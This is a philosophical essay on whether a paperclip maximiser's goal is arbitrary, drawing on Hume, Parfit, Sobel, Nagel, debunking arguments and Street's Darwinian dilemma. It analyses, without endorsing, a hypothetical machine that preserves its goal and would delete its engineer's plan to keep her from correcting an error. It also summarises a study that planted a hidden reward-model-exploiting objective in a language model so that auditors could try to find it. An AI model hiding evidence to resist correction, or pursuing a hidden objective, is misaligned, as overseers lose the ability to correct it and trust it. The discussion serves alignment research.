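A goal can be short, stable and coherent even if there is no reason to pursue it. Most people who call the paperclip maker's goal arbitrary probably mean that it lacks such a reason. They imagine asking the machine why there should be paperclips, and they expect it to have no answer.

"There is no reason to want paperclips" may mean that paperclips serve no further aim, or that nothing about them makes them look worth having. A moral realist who says this usually means that no stance-independent reason favours wanting them.

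### Where the chain of reasons ends

David Hume wrote in 1751 that if you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume thought every such chain of reasons had to stop somewhere, because otherwise people would want each thing only for the sake of another.

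The paperclip maker wants iron ore for steel, steel for wire and wire for paperclips, but it wants paperclips for their own sake. A final goal by definition has no further end to justify it, so the complaint that nothing supports the goal applies as much to freedom from pain, friendship and human welfare as it does to paperclips. A superintelligence that gave up every goal without such support would have no final goals left.

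Someone may answer that human welfare is different because it justifies itself. This must mean that something about welfare makes it worth wanting, not that welfare serves a further end. That may be right, but it is a new claim.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe invites her readers to walk up to someone and say "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what for. If the speaker replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it, a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, the listener will start to doubt that he wants the mud at all.

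"It's delightful" lets Anscombe's listener see why someone might want the mud. It doesn't give a further end that the mud would achieve, but the listener isn't asking for one.

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He didn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this state gave him even a weak reason to turn on radios. He was attacking the theory that a desire is only a disposition to act, and that such a disposition gives a person a reason to act on it.

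The paperclip maker looks rather like the radio man. It has a utility function and takes the action with the highest expected score, but this description doesn't imply that it finds paperclips delightful. If the machine never sees anything as worth wanting, though, the complaint applies equally to a goal of human welfare. If its designers did give it something like delight, it would presumably delight in paperclips and could answer Anscombe's listener. Quinn's argument also concerns whether the man has a reason to turn on radios, and he turns them on whether or not he has one.

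People can find a pursuit pointless even when the person doing it enjoys it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass was good for this man. Many other philosophers think it is obviously worthless and say he has no reason to do it, however much he likes it.

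The philosopher David Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, finds it odd that people judge counting grass more severely than stamp collecting or watching football. A man might waste his life watching football as well as counting grass. Sobel suspects that people find it easier to dismiss a waste of time when nobody they know does it. People may have the same prejudice against wanting paperclips for their own sake, since nobody has ever met anyone who does.

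### Built on sand

A realist's complaint doesn't depend on how anyone feels about paperclips. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that our reasons come from facts about the things we might want, such as what it is like to be in agony. He opposed subjectivists, who think that reasons come from the agent's own desires and can therefore say that the paperclip maker has a reason to mine iron because iron will help it get what it wants.

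Parfit traced desire-based reasons back to their source, much as Hume had done. A desire for paperclips may give a machine a reason to want wire, which gives it a reason to want steel. But the chain always begins with a desire that the agent has no such reason to have. Parfit held that a desire like this can't give anyone a reason for anything, so none of the later reasons holds either. He concluded that subjective theories are "built on sand", and thought that nothing would matter if they were true.

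Hume accepted that a chain of reasons could end in something a person just wants or hates. Parfit thought it had to end in a fact that makes the thing worth wanting or avoiding. Human welfare passes Parfit's test if suffering is bad in itself, and paperclips seem to fail it. This test can separate good goals from bad ones, unlike the objection that a final goal serves no further end.

Parfit likewise held that preferring one thing to another is arbitrary if no facts about them give us a reason to prefer it. For example, we have a reason to prefer the less painful of two operations, but not to prefer one because of the day of the week it falls on.

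Michael Smith made a similar argument about the desires from which reflection starts. Suppose a person's reasons depend on what she would want after carefully examining and improving her desires. If she had begun with different desires, the same process might have led her to want the opposite. Smith concluded that her reasons would then be arbitrary, and that this arbitrariness tends to undermine any authority they seemed to have.

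Parfit relied mainly on the example of agony to argue against subjectivism. *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* illustrates his argument with Agatha, who knows all the relevant facts and reasons without error but has no desire to avoid future agony. Subjectivism seems to imply that she has no reason to avoid it, which Parfit thought plainly false. He also argued that either all desires give us reasons or none do. Since a desire to be in agony gives no reason to be in agony, he concluded that none do.

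The same paper answers that some desires might give reasons while others don't. A woman called Mary wants to run a marathon for its own sake, not for her health or because she expects to enjoy it. Her desire may give her a reason to run even if a desire for agony would give nobody a reason to suffer.

Sobel (2011) replied to Parfit before the book came out. *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* points out that Parfit himself let some unsupported attitudes create reasons. According to Parfit, when we like or dislike a sensation we aren't responding to any reason. Pain is bad because we dislike the sensation, and it would not be bad if we stopped disliking it. So Parfit can't also hold that an attitude gives reasons only if there was a reason to have it. Under that principle, nobody would have a reason to eat the ice cream she likes, and the principle also threatens an infinite regress. Parfit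 could still insist that unsupported desires differ from unsupported likings, but Sobel says he would then be asserting his conclusion rather than arguing for it.

Agatha will hate the agony once it begins. Sobel proposes that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. This rule gives Agatha a reason now to avoid the agony, without requiring anyone to care about any particular thing. Parfit allowed subjectivists to appeal only to present desires, and Sobel sees no good ground for that restriction.

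In his later paper, Sobel asks why it seems so damaging to call an attitude arbitrary. He turns to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether things are good because the gods love them. If torture were wrong only because God happened to dislike it, God might as well have settled the matter by spinning a wheel. Sobel argues that this troubles us because we are already sure that torture is wrong wherever the wheel stops. When nobody thinks there was a right answer beforehand, calling an attitude arbitrary is no longer a forceful objection. If a friend asks what dessert to bring and you tell her that you like salted caramel, she won't reply that your preference is arbitrary and so gives her no reason to bring it.

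This seems right, so the charge of arbitrariness can't establish realism by itself. But it does little to clear the paperclip maker of that charge, because Sobel defends only a claim about matters of taste, such as whisky and pyjamas. He is willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that moral reasons outweigh our wants elsewhere. A machine bending wire on an empty planet might be like the person who likes caramel. But if there is a stance-independent reason not to kill people, a machine that takes cities apart for their steel is in a different position.

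A realist can therefore accept everything Sobel says about desserts and still hold that the paperclip maker ought to stop. But the realist then needs a particular moral truth about people, because the lack of support for wanting paperclips isn't enough to show that the paperclip maker ought to stop.

### Would a superintelligence discover moral truths?

Suppose there are such truths, including that suffering is bad whoever suffers. People discover facts about numbers by thinking, though nobody has ever seen a number or detected one with an instrument. Realists often say that we learn moral truths in a similar way, so a mind far better than ours at abstract thought should learn more of them. Learning that something is terrible also seems unlike learning the height of a mountain, because a person who fully understands how bad torture is surely wants it to stop.

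Dung discusses a version of this argument that he finds in Häggström's work. It combines moral realism with the claim that moral truths are knowable and with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and would have some motivation to do it.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would accept or lean towards both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

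The argument still has to get the machine to form the moral belief, and then to act on it.

Bostrom doubts that even a superintelligence would have to form this belief. He allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. But a machine might be intelligent in his instrumental sense and still lack some other faculty that moral understanding requires. His example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, as Parfit claims, but he could still be excellent at planning.

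A paperclip maker's mistakes in physics or mathematics would reduce its output, since its bridges would fall down or its factories would run out of wire. It also needs to know what humans think is right. But being wrong about what is actually right wouldn't reduce its output, so nothing in its work would correct the error. This gives a reason to suppose that it lacks only the ability to reason about morality, which can otherwise seem arbitrary if people use one general ability to reason about physics, mathematics and morality.

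Parfit's argument against subjectivism works only if Agatha is possible. She knows all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning, yet she isn't moved by a stance-independent reason. If such a mind is possible, perfect information and perfect reasoning aren't enough to make a mind care about what it has reason to care about. A realist may say that Agatha is irrational in a deeper way, because she fails to respond to a reason she has. But then we need grounds for thinking that a superintelligence would be rational in this deeper way, and its skill at planning doesn't provide them.

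Another approach is to derive morality from the requirements of acting at all. *General purpose intelligence* mentions A. Kornai, who applies this approach, taken from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), to the morality of AI. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since she claims this right only as an agent, she must grant it to every other agent too. A machine that destroyed people would then contradict itself.

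The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. The paperclip maker needs electricity and will defend its power supply against anyone who tries to cut it off, but it can do this without thinking that they are wronging it. If it claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to people.

### Would the belief move it?

Hume held that beliefs alone never lead to action, because an agent must also want something. If he was right, the paperclip maker could learn that it ought to stop and still keep making paperclips.

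Bostrom thinks that Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but a strong enough standing desire for paperclips could still outweigh them. Or engineers might be able to build a highly capable system so unlike us that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and therefore no moral beliefs to motivate it.

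A realist can answer that moral insight may weaken other desires as well as compete with them. For example, people who visit a slaughterhouse sometimes lose their appetite for meat. This is a fair reply if the question is what a machine would probably do. But Bostrom needs only the possibility of a machine whose desire survives, and the slaughterhouse example doesn't show that every desire would disappear.

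Dung argues that internalism doesn't settle the matter, because it limits only what we may call a sincere moral judgement. Internalism says that no one can sincerely make a moral judgement without being at all motivated by it. Dung considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about it. One might be a professor of ethics who gives her friends excellent moral advice but has no motivation to follow it herself. Internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist. They say that when she tells herself "I ought to keep my promise", she isn't really making a moral judgement. She may only be reporting what other people call obligatory, or may not fully grasp the concept of obligation.

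Internalism holds that a sincere moral judgement includes some motivation to act on it. On this view, a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but it would still have killed everyone. Internalism therefore connects moral belief to action only by making the belief harder to acquire. A machine could read every book on ethics and pass every exam without ever making a sincere moral judgement.

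Dung grants the realist the strongest version of internalism, but many internalists hold weaker versions. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its wish for paperclips might be very strong.

Dung concludes that critics of the orthogonality thesis need a different argument, one showing that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a very wide range of real tasks while rewarding it for almost anything.

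In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong stays out of the argument about realism because philosophers disagree about what realism means and nobody can currently settle the matter by observation. He asks instead which motives people could build into a machine. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to detonate on the grounds that people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. Anyone who says that it must refuse has to claim that no highly capable agent could have detonating as a goal.

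Armstrong also imagines a powerful being that threatens to destroy humanity unless people design a capable machine with some unpleasant goal. The being promises that nobody will ever run the machine, so people would have no moral objection to designing it. It is hard to believe they would fail. A realist could reply that the people want the goal only as a means of staying alive, whereas the machine would have to want it for its own sake. But the people don't have to hold the goal themselves, and the realist would still have to explain why every design they tried would fail.

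### If there is no reason for anything

The paperclip maker might also look for stance-independent reasons and find that there are none. Nothing would then support its goal, but nothing would support making staples, promoting human welfare or switching itself off either. Nor would there be any reason to follow the rule that an agent should give up unsupported goals.

The machine would still prefer outcomes with more paperclips, and learning that no reason supports any option wouldn't give it a motive to change course.

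Parfit might reply that if no goal is objectively good, nothing matters. *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* answers that it would still matter to Mary whether she ran her marathon. A follower of Parfit can say that this is only a fact about Mary's psychology and gives her no genuine reason to run, but that fact is enough to motivate her to run.

Some realists suggest a wager. If nothing matters, we lose nothing by acting as though something does, so even a small chance that realism is true should decide what we do. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks there is a 1% chance of a stance-independent reason to promote human welfare, and a 99% chance that there are no reasons at all. By this argument, it should promote welfare rather than make paperclips, because welfare is the only one of the two goals it might have a reason to pursue.

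The machine measures outcomes in paperclips, though. It expects to make, say, a million of them if it carries on and none if it switches to promoting welfare, whether or not realism is true. The probability of realism therefore makes no difference to its choice. An agent would accept the wager if its final goal were to do whatever is right.

### Seeing the arbitrariness and carrying on

In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel argued that human life is absurd because people can see that their aims lack any ultimate support, yet they keep pursuing them and can't help taking them seriously. People worry about their careers, their looks and their quarrels, but they can also step back and watch themselves as they might watch an ant struggling up a heap of sand. From there, everything they care about seems arbitrary. Nagel thought a mouse's life isn't absurd because a mouse can't step back in this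 way.

Nagel rejected several more familiar explanations of why life is absurd: that we are tiny, that we will die, and that our chains of justification never reach a satisfying end. Nobody needs a further justification for taking an aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from putting his hand on a hot stove. He also didn't think that serving a larger purpose would help. Discovering that other creatures were raising us for food wouldn't give our lives meaning, and we could step back and doubt even a more flattering purpose, such as serving the glory of God.

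According to Nagel, people who step back keep using their ordinary standards because stepping back doesn't show them better ones. But they now notice that they can justify these standards only by appealing to them again. He compared this with scepticism about the external world. Someone who realises that she can't prove she isn't dreaming still expects the floor to hold her when she gets out of bed. In both cases people return to their old convictions, perhaps with a little irony. Nagel added that if nothing matters, then the fact that nothing matters doesn't matter either.

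If Nagel is right, the third premise of the argument from arbitrariness is false when "arbitrary" means "without ultimate support", because many agents have reflected on their goals, seen that they are arbitrary in this sense, and kept them.

The comparison with a machine is imperfect, because people may carry on partly out of necessity. They get hungry and lonely whatever they conclude about the universe. Nagel allowed that someone might let his life drift, following his impulses without treating them as important aims, but thought this would do him considerable psychological harm. A superintelligence could rewrite itself to drop its goal, but Nagel's view from outside doesn't give it a motive to do so. If anything, the machine might find it easier than people do to carry on. People feel uneasy when they see their lives from outside because they want their lives to be worth taking seriously,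 and a paperclip maker without that wish would have no reason for unease or irony.

### Experiments on believing in objective morality

Some psychologists have tested whether thinking of morality as objective changes what people do. If that view had no effect even on people, it would be harder to believe that a machine would change its goal after becoming a moral realist.

In the first study in *Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012), Durwin worked as a street canvasser near subway stations in the Boston area for a charity that helps impoverished children, and 138 passersby stopped to talk to him. He asked 46 of them whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong" wherever you come from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. The remaining 47 heard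 neither question. He then made the usual appeal for money.

People who had heard the question about objective right and wrong were twice as likely to donate as those who had heard the question denying absolute answers or those who had heard neither. If the questions had made no difference, gaps this large would have appeared only about 1% of the time.

Durwin knew the hypothesis and assigned people to the groups in sequence, so he might have unintentionally been more persuasive with some of them. Young and Durwin report finding the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis.

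For a second experiment, they recruited 200 people online, paid each 11 cents, and analysed the answers of 191. This time they told one group that it is up to each person to discover their own moral truths, and asked the control group about the value of online studies. They asked everyone how much of $20 they would consider giving to a charity of their choice. The table shows the results.

| Question | People | Average amount | Would give something |
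|---|---|---|---|
| Some things are just right or wrong | 74 | $9.86 | 59 (80%) |
| People discover their own moral truths | 58 | $7.32 | 52 (90%) |
| Online studies are beneficial | 59 | $6.17 | 53 (90%) |

The average offer was highest in the group that had read about objective morality, and more people in that group offered the full $20. A slightly smaller share of the group offered anything, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The question had seemed to turn refusals into donations in Boston, but online, where the money was imaginary, it seemed only to raise the amounts.

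*Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*, a 2013 paper by the psychologists Rai and Holyoak, describes two experiments on dishonesty. In one, some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, and others read an absolutist argument against it. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle for a real prize than those who read the absolutist argument or those in a control group. In the other experiment, participants read either a relativist or an absolutist definition of morality, and those who read the relativist one said they would be more willing to commit petty theft.

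These results only roughly agree with the Boston ones. In the raffle experiment, reading the relativist argument made participants behave worse than the control group. In both of Young and Durwin's experiments, the difference came from the question affirming objective morality, and the question denying it had no clear effect. Readers of the relativist text were also asked to tolerate a harmful practice, which alone might have made cheating seem less serious to them, whatever they came to believe about moral truth.

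All of these are priming studies, in which experimenters briefly brought an idea to participants' minds and then looked for a change in behaviour. Other researchers using larger samples have had trouble reproducing many priming results from this period, including the well-known finding that thoughts of cleanliness make people's moral judgements less severe.

Priming someone with an idea is also different from making her believe it. In Boston, all but one of the people asked a question agreed with it, whichever question they heard, and 195 of the 200 people online agreed with theirs. The question probably didn't change most of these people's minds about morality. It may only have drawn their attention to one of two ideas they already half accepted.

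The experimenters also didn't have to persuade anyone to want something new. The Boston canvasser got people to agree that the charity's goals were worthwhile before he asked for money. Young and Durwin deliberately chose a case in which most people already thought giving was good, and they warn that the effect might differ on controversial questions. They also mention that other researchers have linked moral realism to violence such as suicide bombings. Believing that morality is objective may only make people act more firmly on whatever moral views they have.

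Young and Durwin suggest that the idea of real moral facts may make people more afraid of punishment by God or their neighbours, more ashamed of behaving badly, or more eager to see themselves as good. It may also make them feel closer to strangers who share the same morality. All of these explanations rely on motives that people already had before the study. The paperclip maker has no such motives unless someone builds them in, so the doubled donation rate in Boston is very weak evidence about what it would do if it became convinced that moral facts exist.

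## Arbitrary because of how the goal arose

Even someone who can't prove that paperclips aren't worth wanting may call a machine's goal of making them arbitrary because of how the goal arose. A programmer may have chosen paperclips as a test product because there was a box of them on his desk, an engineer may have typed the wrong word, or training may have gone wrong in a way nobody noticed. In the first case, the machine would have had the goal of making staples if there had been a stapler on the desk instead.

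People make the same complaint about one another's opinions. "You only believe that because your parents did" is sometimes a good criticism, and someone who takes it seriously may change her mind. Philosophers call this debunking, which means undermining an attitude by showing that its cause had nothing to do with whether it is correct. A superintelligence could read the records of its own development. If debunking works on goals as it does on beliefs, those records might give it a reason to abandon its goal of making paperclips.

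### Confidence from a coin toss

Suppose a man knows that a sealed box contains either a red ball or a blue one, and thinks the two equally likely. The next morning he is 90% confident that the ball is red. He then learns that a hypnotist tossed a coin during the night, planning to make him 90% confident of red if it landed heads and 90% confident of blue if it landed tails. If he has no other evidence, he should go back to 50%.

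Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the reason:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | red) / P(evidence | blue).

The evidence is the coin landing heads, which had a chance of one half whichever ball was in the box, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay even. Now suppose a friend who names the right colour nine times out of ten had looked in the box and told him it was red. The fraction would be 0.9/0.1, or 9, and he would be right to be 90% confident. His confidence might feel the same in both cases, but only the friend's report would probably have been different if the ball had been blue.

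Explaining what caused a belief doesn't always discredit it. White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with an example. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it.

### When a belief's history matters

Most real cases are harder to judge than the coin toss. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having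 gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's story to pose a puzzle. Factors that have no bearing on the truth have influenced nearly all our beliefs. If such influences always made beliefs irrational, we would have to give up nearly everything we think. But if they never did, we could learn that someone had brainwashed us and still rationally keep the same beliefs.

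Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could count themselves lucky that their upbringing had inclined them towards it. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine can't dismiss the news so easily.

In her own example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that your grandmother needs a puppy. Then the researchers write to say that half the videos contained hidden images that made people misread the data, and that they can't tell you which video you saw. It would be foolish to reply that your video must have had no hidden images because pet therapy obviously works. The researchers have no reason to worry about their own view of the data. Someone may have manipulated them too, but they have no evidence of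 it, whereas you have evidence that the chance you were manipulated is about 50%.

Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and your arguments for it, to think you are mistaken about it. A stricter rule would make you revise whenever you lacked independent reason to think you were reliable. White distrusts that rule because nobody can show independently that they aren't a brain in a vat, so the rule leads to general scepticism. He infers that we must sometimes trust our own reasoning from within, but Vavova thinks her weaker rule makes this unnecessary.

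White and Vavova also disagree about why Cohen's discovery was disturbing. White thinks the real trouble was that other intelligent philosophers disagreed with Cohen. Vavova answers that an influence can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone in the same way, nobody would disagree, but everyone would still have reason to distrust their beliefs.

Others try to avoid the problem by arguing that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion, in which case Cohen might have been rational at either university. Vavova points out that bias or wishful thinking could still have made him break his own standards of reasoning. Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that these influences can matter even when they don't defeat a belief. In what he calls "gray cases", they may justify worrying about the belief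 and checking it, but not giving it up.

### Whether a goal can lose its support

Debunking also applies to goals that rest on beliefs. Suppose a woman wants to live in silence for its own sake because she believes that a silent life is good. She then learns that a hypnotist implanted this belief after tossing a coin to decide whether she would believe it about a life of silence or a life of constant conversation. She no longer has any reason to think that silence is especially good, and her wish for it may fade.

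The paperclip maker's goal doesn't depend on a belief like hers. The machine has beliefs, such as that a certain alloy bends without breaking, and it should reconsider any that came from a coin toss. But its utility function would count paperclips whether or not the machine believed they were good, so discrediting that belief wouldn't change how it ranked outcomes.

It is also unclear what the machine should go back to. The man with the sealed box could return to the 50% he started from. But if a coin toss decided whether the machine's goal would be to make paperclips or staples, the machine had neither goal before the toss. If it now valued both equally and gave half its steel to staples, it would make about half as many paperclips, which is a loss by its present goal.

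Vavova imagines a version of Cohen's case in which everything he believes rests on his belief in the distinction he learned at Oxford. To check that belief independently, he would have to set aside all his other beliefs too, and he would have nothing left to check it with. Her principle therefore doesn't require him to revise it. The paperclip maker's final goal has a similar place among its preferences. If the machine set aside the goal and everything it wants because of it, it would still know a lot of physics, but it would have no preference about what to do with that knowledge. A machine with two final goals, however, could judge one by the other.

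Some philosophers think that wanting something always involves seeing it as good in some way, roughly as Anscombe's listener expected of the man who wanted a saucer of mud. If they are right, even the paperclip maker must see paperclips as good, and an accidental origin might discredit that appearance. But discredited appearances often persist, as when a straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. That person ignores how the stick looks because she wants to know its real shape. The paperclip maker would ignore how good paperclips seemed only if it wanted to pursue what was really good, and by assumption it just wants paperclips.

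### The typing error

Suppose an engineer is writing the line of code that sets what a machine should maximise. She means to type "staples" but has been answering an email about office supplies, and types "paperclips". Years later the machine finds her original plan and learns of the mistake.

How the machine responds depends on what its engineer built. One possible machine has the goal of making paperclips. Another has the goal of making as many as possible of whatever its engineer intended it to make, and has been making paperclips because it inferred from the program that she intended them. Suppose each could use its remaining steel to make either a million paperclips or a million staples. Before finding the plan, the second machine assigns a 99% probability to her having meant paperclips. Afterwards, it assigns a 98% probability to her having meant staples. The table shows the expected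 utility of each option.

| | A million paperclips | A million staples |
|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips, before finding the plan | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Wants paperclips, afterwards | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Wants what the engineer intended, before | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Wants what the engineer intended, afterwards | 20,000 | 980,000 |

Only the second machine has a reason to switch to staples. Switching wouldn't change its final goal, because paperclips were only an instrumental goal.

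The first machine can agree that its goal is a mistake, but the mistake is the engineer's, judged by what she planned to do. Discovering it might still change the machine's behaviour. The machine now knows that she would probably want to correct the error if she noticed it, and that a corrected machine would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to delete the plan before she sees it.

The second machine's goal could also have an accidental origin. Perhaps the engineer meant to make it follow her whole team's intentions but typed only her own name. When the machine discovers this, it will ask what she intended, find that she wanted it to follow the team, and do so. If a random hardware fault had instead made it care about her intentions, she might never have intended it to care about them. The machine would then have to work out what she would want it to do, and might shut itself down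 if she would want that. In both cases, it responds to the accident as it does because of the goal it already has.

An accident can also change a machine's goal after it has started work. Suppose a stray particle from space strikes the paperclip maker's memory and turns its goal into making staples. Before the accident, the machine had the usual reason to preserve its goal, so it would have kept backup copies and repaired any damage. But if the damage gets past these precautions, the altered machine has no reason to restore the old goal, because doing so would mean fewer staples.

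### Street's dilemma for realists

A moral realist might still say that origins matter. If there is a truth about which goals are worth having, a goal that arose by accident is very unlikely to be one of them. Sharon Street, who defended the man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, uses this thought against realism. She argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that their children's survival matters and that kindness should be returned, and ancestors who felt this way left more descendants than those who didn't. If human males had evolved, like male lions, to kill offspring that weren't their own, our considered moral views would probably be very different.

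A realist has to explain how this history relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our values might still match moral truth, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. Natural selection would have pushed them around the way wind and tides push a boat whose owner hopes to reach Bermuda.

Realists may reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflecting on a value always means judging it by other values we hold. If natural selection distorted all our values, the ones we use to make corrections are distorted too.

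The alternative is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science because a simpler explanation works better. A Venus flytrap closes on an insect because plants with that mechanism did well. Similarly, the feeling that we ought to return favours may have spread because it led our ancestors to return them, which brought them help in future. This explanation works whether or not the feeling corresponds to a moral truth.

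Antirealists, who think that truths about value depend on what valuers care about, avoid the dilemma. They can accept whatever biologists discover about why people dislike breaking their bones. On one such view, breaking your bones is bad because you think it is bad and would still think so after reflection. Evolution gave you the attitudes you started with, but on this view there is no independent truth about value that those attitudes could fail to match.

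Street adds that the argument doesn't depend on evolution. Any cause would do if it influenced our values deeply enough and if the best scientific explanation of its effects didn't mention moral truths. The engineer's typing error meets both conditions for the paperclip maker.

A machine would have to take its origin seriously if it believed that paperclips are worth making regardless of what anyone wants, and wanted them for that reason. To keep this belief after finding the engineer's plan, it would have to suppose that a slip during an email happened to pick out something truly worth making. It would have good independent reason to doubt this, and might lose interest in paperclips. But this machine is a moral realist whose goal depends on a belief, and designers could build a paperclip maker with neither feature.

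Street's argument also makes it risky for realists to object to a goal because it arose by accident. If a goal is arbitrary whenever its cause had no connection with moral truth, a realist who calls the goal of making paperclips arbitrary for this reason must explain why loving one's children isn't arbitrary too. An antirealist doesn't have to explain this, but can't object that the typing error had no connection with the truth about what machines should want, because antirealists deny that there is an independent truth about that.

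In *Darwin and moral realism* (2011), Knut Olav Skarsaune defends realists by considering what follows if a claim about value, such as that pleasure is usually good, is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, evolution led us to something good by making us like pleasure. If it is false, many of our values are mistaken, and realists should accept that sceptical result. He argues that Darwin doesn't add to realists' existing worries in either case. This is better than the foolish reply to the pet therapy researchers, because Skarsaune doesn't assume that the claim is true. But realists who want to be confident that pleasure is usually good still seem to need the belief that evolution gave us. The realist paperclip maker could use the same defence, noting that if paperclips are good, the typing error was fortunate.

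### Parental love and sugar

People have long known that evolution shaped many of their desires, so their reactions are some evidence of how learning a desire's origin affects it. Parents who learn why natural selection favoured love for children don't usually love their own any less, and most would refuse a pill that made them indifferent. Many of the same people regret their taste for sugar and would gladly take a pill that made them prefer carrots. Evolution produced both desires, so an evolutionary origin can't by itself explain why people want to keep one and be rid of the other.

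The difference comes from what else they want. Sugar damages their teeth and health, which they care about, whereas losing their love for their children would damage one of the things they care about most. Someone whose taste for sugar came entirely from childhood visits to a generous grandmother would have the same reason to regret it. As Street says, people can notice a tendency that evolution gave them, step back from it and decide to fight it.

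A desire's history can still be useful to know. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison in it can do harm. Such tastes stand in for natural selection, which would otherwise have eliminated animals that ate the wrong things. Sweetness may once have been a fairly good sign that food was worth eating. Someone who learns that the taste for it evolved before cheap sweets existed has reason to stop trusting it as a guide to nutrition. This is ordinary debunking of a belief, and it affects her behaviour because she wants to be healthy. If she ate sugar only for pleasure and didn't care about her health, learning this would give her no reason to stop.

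Some people object to a desire purely because of where it came from. A man who discovered that an advertising agency had given him his lifelong ambition might want to be rid of it, even if it had made him happy. But his reaction depends on a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, against ambitions that other people planted in him for their own profit. The paperclip maker would react this way only if it had a similar preference.

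### Planted preferences in a language model

Heylighen doubts that any of this applies to today's large language models. He argues that living things have their own goals because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a language model takes its goals from users' requests. But training can also give a model tendencies that no user asked for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model such a tendency. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers first had a language model read invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors.

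The resulting model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited errors that it had read about but that the researchers had never trained it to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the more general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Four teams who didn't know about this aim then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

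The preference for chocolate is odd and has an odd history, but it seems to resemble the concern for staples in the machine that follows its engineer's intentions, because it depends on a belief about what reward models like. If the model came to believe that reward models hate chocolate, we would expect it to leave chocolate out. The general aim of getting high scores doesn't depend on that belief in the same way. Learning that researchers had planted this aim would give the model a reason to drop it only if the aim conflicted with something else the model cared about. There might well be such a conflict, since developers also train these models to be helpful and honest.

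The study tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim, not whether the model would keep the aim after learning where it came from. A model told that one of its habits came from a mistake in training may take this as a request to stop, and a model trained to be obliging will probably stop. An experiment on whether the origin itself matters would have to rule this out. Researchers could tell some copies of the model that the habit was a mistake and others that it was deliberate, while telling all of them that nobody minds whether they keep it. If the copies told about the mistake still dropped the habit more often, that would be some evidence that an accidental origin mattered to the model. The researchers would then need to find out whether training had taught it to care about how its habits arose.

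## Arbitrary by the agent's own standards

If "arbitrary" means failing a standard that the agent itself holds, the third premise of the argument from arbitrariness is easy to believe, because the agent has a motive to change its goal. For example, a machine that dropped a habit because the habit came from a mistake would be applying its own standard against habits acquired by accident.

The first premise is now the doubtful one, because the paperclip maker, as Bostrom describes it, wants only paperclips and so holds no standard that its goal could fail. The argument might still work for machines that do hold such a standard. How much this helps the argument depends on what the standard would lead a machine to revise, and on whether every sufficiently intelligent machine would have to hold one.

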